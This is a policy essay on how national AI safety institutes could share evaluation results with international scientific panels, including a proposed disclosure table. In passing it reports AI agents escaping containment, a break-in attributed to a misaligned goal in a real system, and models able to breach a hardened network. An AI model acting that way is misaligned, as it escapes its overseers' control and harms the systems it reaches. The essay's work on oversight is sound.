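Governments have built the commission twice and have barely started on the others. This is roughly what one would expect, since the commission costs little and binds nobody. Ho and colleagues recognised that the collaborative, by spreading powerful AI, would also spread its dangerous uses. The safety project depends on companies' willingness to share their models, which UK AISI has found to be uncertain.

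A year later, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and Oxford University's Martin School made a narrower proposal. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), by Pouget, Dennis, Bateman and colleagues, suggested splitting the scientific work between a UN process with broad membership and a faster, independent one on the risks of advanced AI. Governments have more or less done this, with the UN Panel covering nearly all AI topics for all countries and Bengio's Safety Report team covering frontier risks.

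In practice the two tracks are less distinct. They share a leader, and the UN has been quicker than its reputation suggests, releasing an unedited advance version of its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event. The brief found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about this was not evidence that AI would stay controllable. It treated the subject more carefully than the Panel's July report did. But the split does not help either track get unpublished test results.

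Proposals since then have dealt more with testing. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by researchers from several countries in 2025, argued that rivals could share some safety work, including risk evaluations, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment that gives qualified independent evaluators enough access. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

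Convening states would be the easiest of these to start. It would need a list of thresholds and a trusted body to report that a model had crossed one, and institutes could do that reporting. UK AISI's finding that two models could break into a hardened network would have been a good occasion for a meeting. Verification would need rights of access like the IAEA's, and the US government opposes international regulation. Politico reported (cited by Uuk) that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement anyway.

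On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies agreed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. They also agreed to create a public repository, which might hold test protocols, benchmarks and results, and they want incident reports to use the same categories. The declaration says the International Network could help make results comparable.

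This is the closest thing yet to a channel from institutes to panels, but nobody has to use it. The declaration sets no deadline, names no one to run the repository and doesn't define "non-sensitive". The French safety group CeSIA says it has no means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. Eight of the Network's ten members have signed at least one of the September call and the Paris declaration. South Korea and the United States have signed neither.

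Mutual recognition would go a step beyond publishing results, because each country would accept another's test in place of its own. The EU and the US already do this with inspections of medicine factories. Developers would benefit from having fewer tests. Without it, if five institutes each wanted a model for two weeks, a developer would have to wait ten weeks or give all five access at once.

Mutual recognition would have little to apply to for now, because a country can only excuse a developer from a test that it would otherwise require, and hardly any country requires one. Institutes also get different scores from the same test, as the Network's first exercise showed, so developers might take their models to whichever institute was easiest to satisfy. The EU could start by treating a UK AISI evaluation as evidence in its own assessments. Britain's latest bilateral deal, the Cabinet Office's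 *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is much more modest. It covers good practice in testing and knowledge of models' capabilities and risks, and creates no legal obligations.

### What a workable link could look like

A link that could start soon would have to preserve institutes' access to models while giving the panels information they can't already read. The table sketches one such link. The time periods in it are suggestions, based partly on what institutes already manage.

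| What the institute hands over | Who gets it | When | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of completed evaluations, with dates and subjects but no results | Everyone | Every three months | The institute's government |
| Methods, scores and uncertainty for a released model, in a standard format | Everyone | Within 30 days of release | Nobody else for open-weight models; the developer, in advance, for closed ones |
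| The full report on a closed model | Two or three named panel writers, who may read it but not copy it | Within two weeks of the end of testing | The developer and the institute's government |
| Working attacks and prompts that defeat safeguards | The developer; nobody on a panel | Immediately | Nobody else |
| Notice that an agent has escaped and reached outside systems | The affected country first, then both panels | Within 72 hours for the country | Nobody, if the law requires it |

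The list of evaluations may be the most useful item. Suppose an institute tests 40 models, finds serious problems in four and publishes only those four results. A panel relying on the published results would see serious problems in every model, when the true rate was one in ten. If the institute published only reassuring results, the panel would see no serious problems at all. With the list, the panel would at least know how many evaluations were unpublished.

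Thirty days for the summary should be manageable, since both institutes have often published sooner. If a developer needed longer to fix a flaw, the institute could withhold the details for up to 90 days, a common limit in software security, but still publish the score on time. For a model that never reaches the market, the summary could follow six months after testing. Without such a rule, no outsider would learn about the models that companies use only internally. This matters because some of the models that escaped in the summer were still in testing.

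The idea of letting writers read confidential material comes from the EU panel's rules. They could not cite it, but they could check the public summary against it and state either that the summary was fair or that they could not confirm this. The institute should mark every redaction and name who asked for it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a password or a bad result was removed.

This would have changed little for GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing ended on 13 November, so panel writers could have read the full report by 27 November, four days before the public saw the results. The gain would be much larger for the evaluations that CAISI has never published, and for UK AISI's 2025 estimate of the gap between open and closed models, which stayed internal until July 2026.

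Panels should also be able to ask institutes for tests. A third of the UN Panel's members, 14 people, might request an evaluation in Swahili or a repeat of a result that only a developer had reported. The institute would have two weeks to accept or publish its reasons for refusing. It would keep control of its staff and computers, and countries without an institute would have some influence over what the institutes look for.

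The main difficulty is getting developers to consent. If a developer can object after seeing a result, it will object to the worst ones, so it has to agree to the rules before testing starts. The companies that signed the Paris declaration have already accepted this principle for non-sensitive findings. Governments are large customers and could prefer developers that also accept it for sensitive findings.

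The US government could also influence access, whatever the contracts provided. An American administration that asked companies to hold models back from UK AISI would be unlikely to welcome a reading room for a UN body with Chinese and Russian members. The confidential reports would therefore have to go first to the lead writers of the Safety Report, whose secretariat already includes UK AISI staff, while the UN Panel would get the public summaries. This would be unfair to countries with no adviser on the Safety Report, but better than what they get now. The UN Panel could ask for the same access after the arrangement had run for a year without a leak.

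The American institute would probably stay out at first, and China's institutions almost certainly would. Britain could begin without either of them by publishing the list of UK AISI's completed evaluations next month, leaving out the developers' names if they objected.
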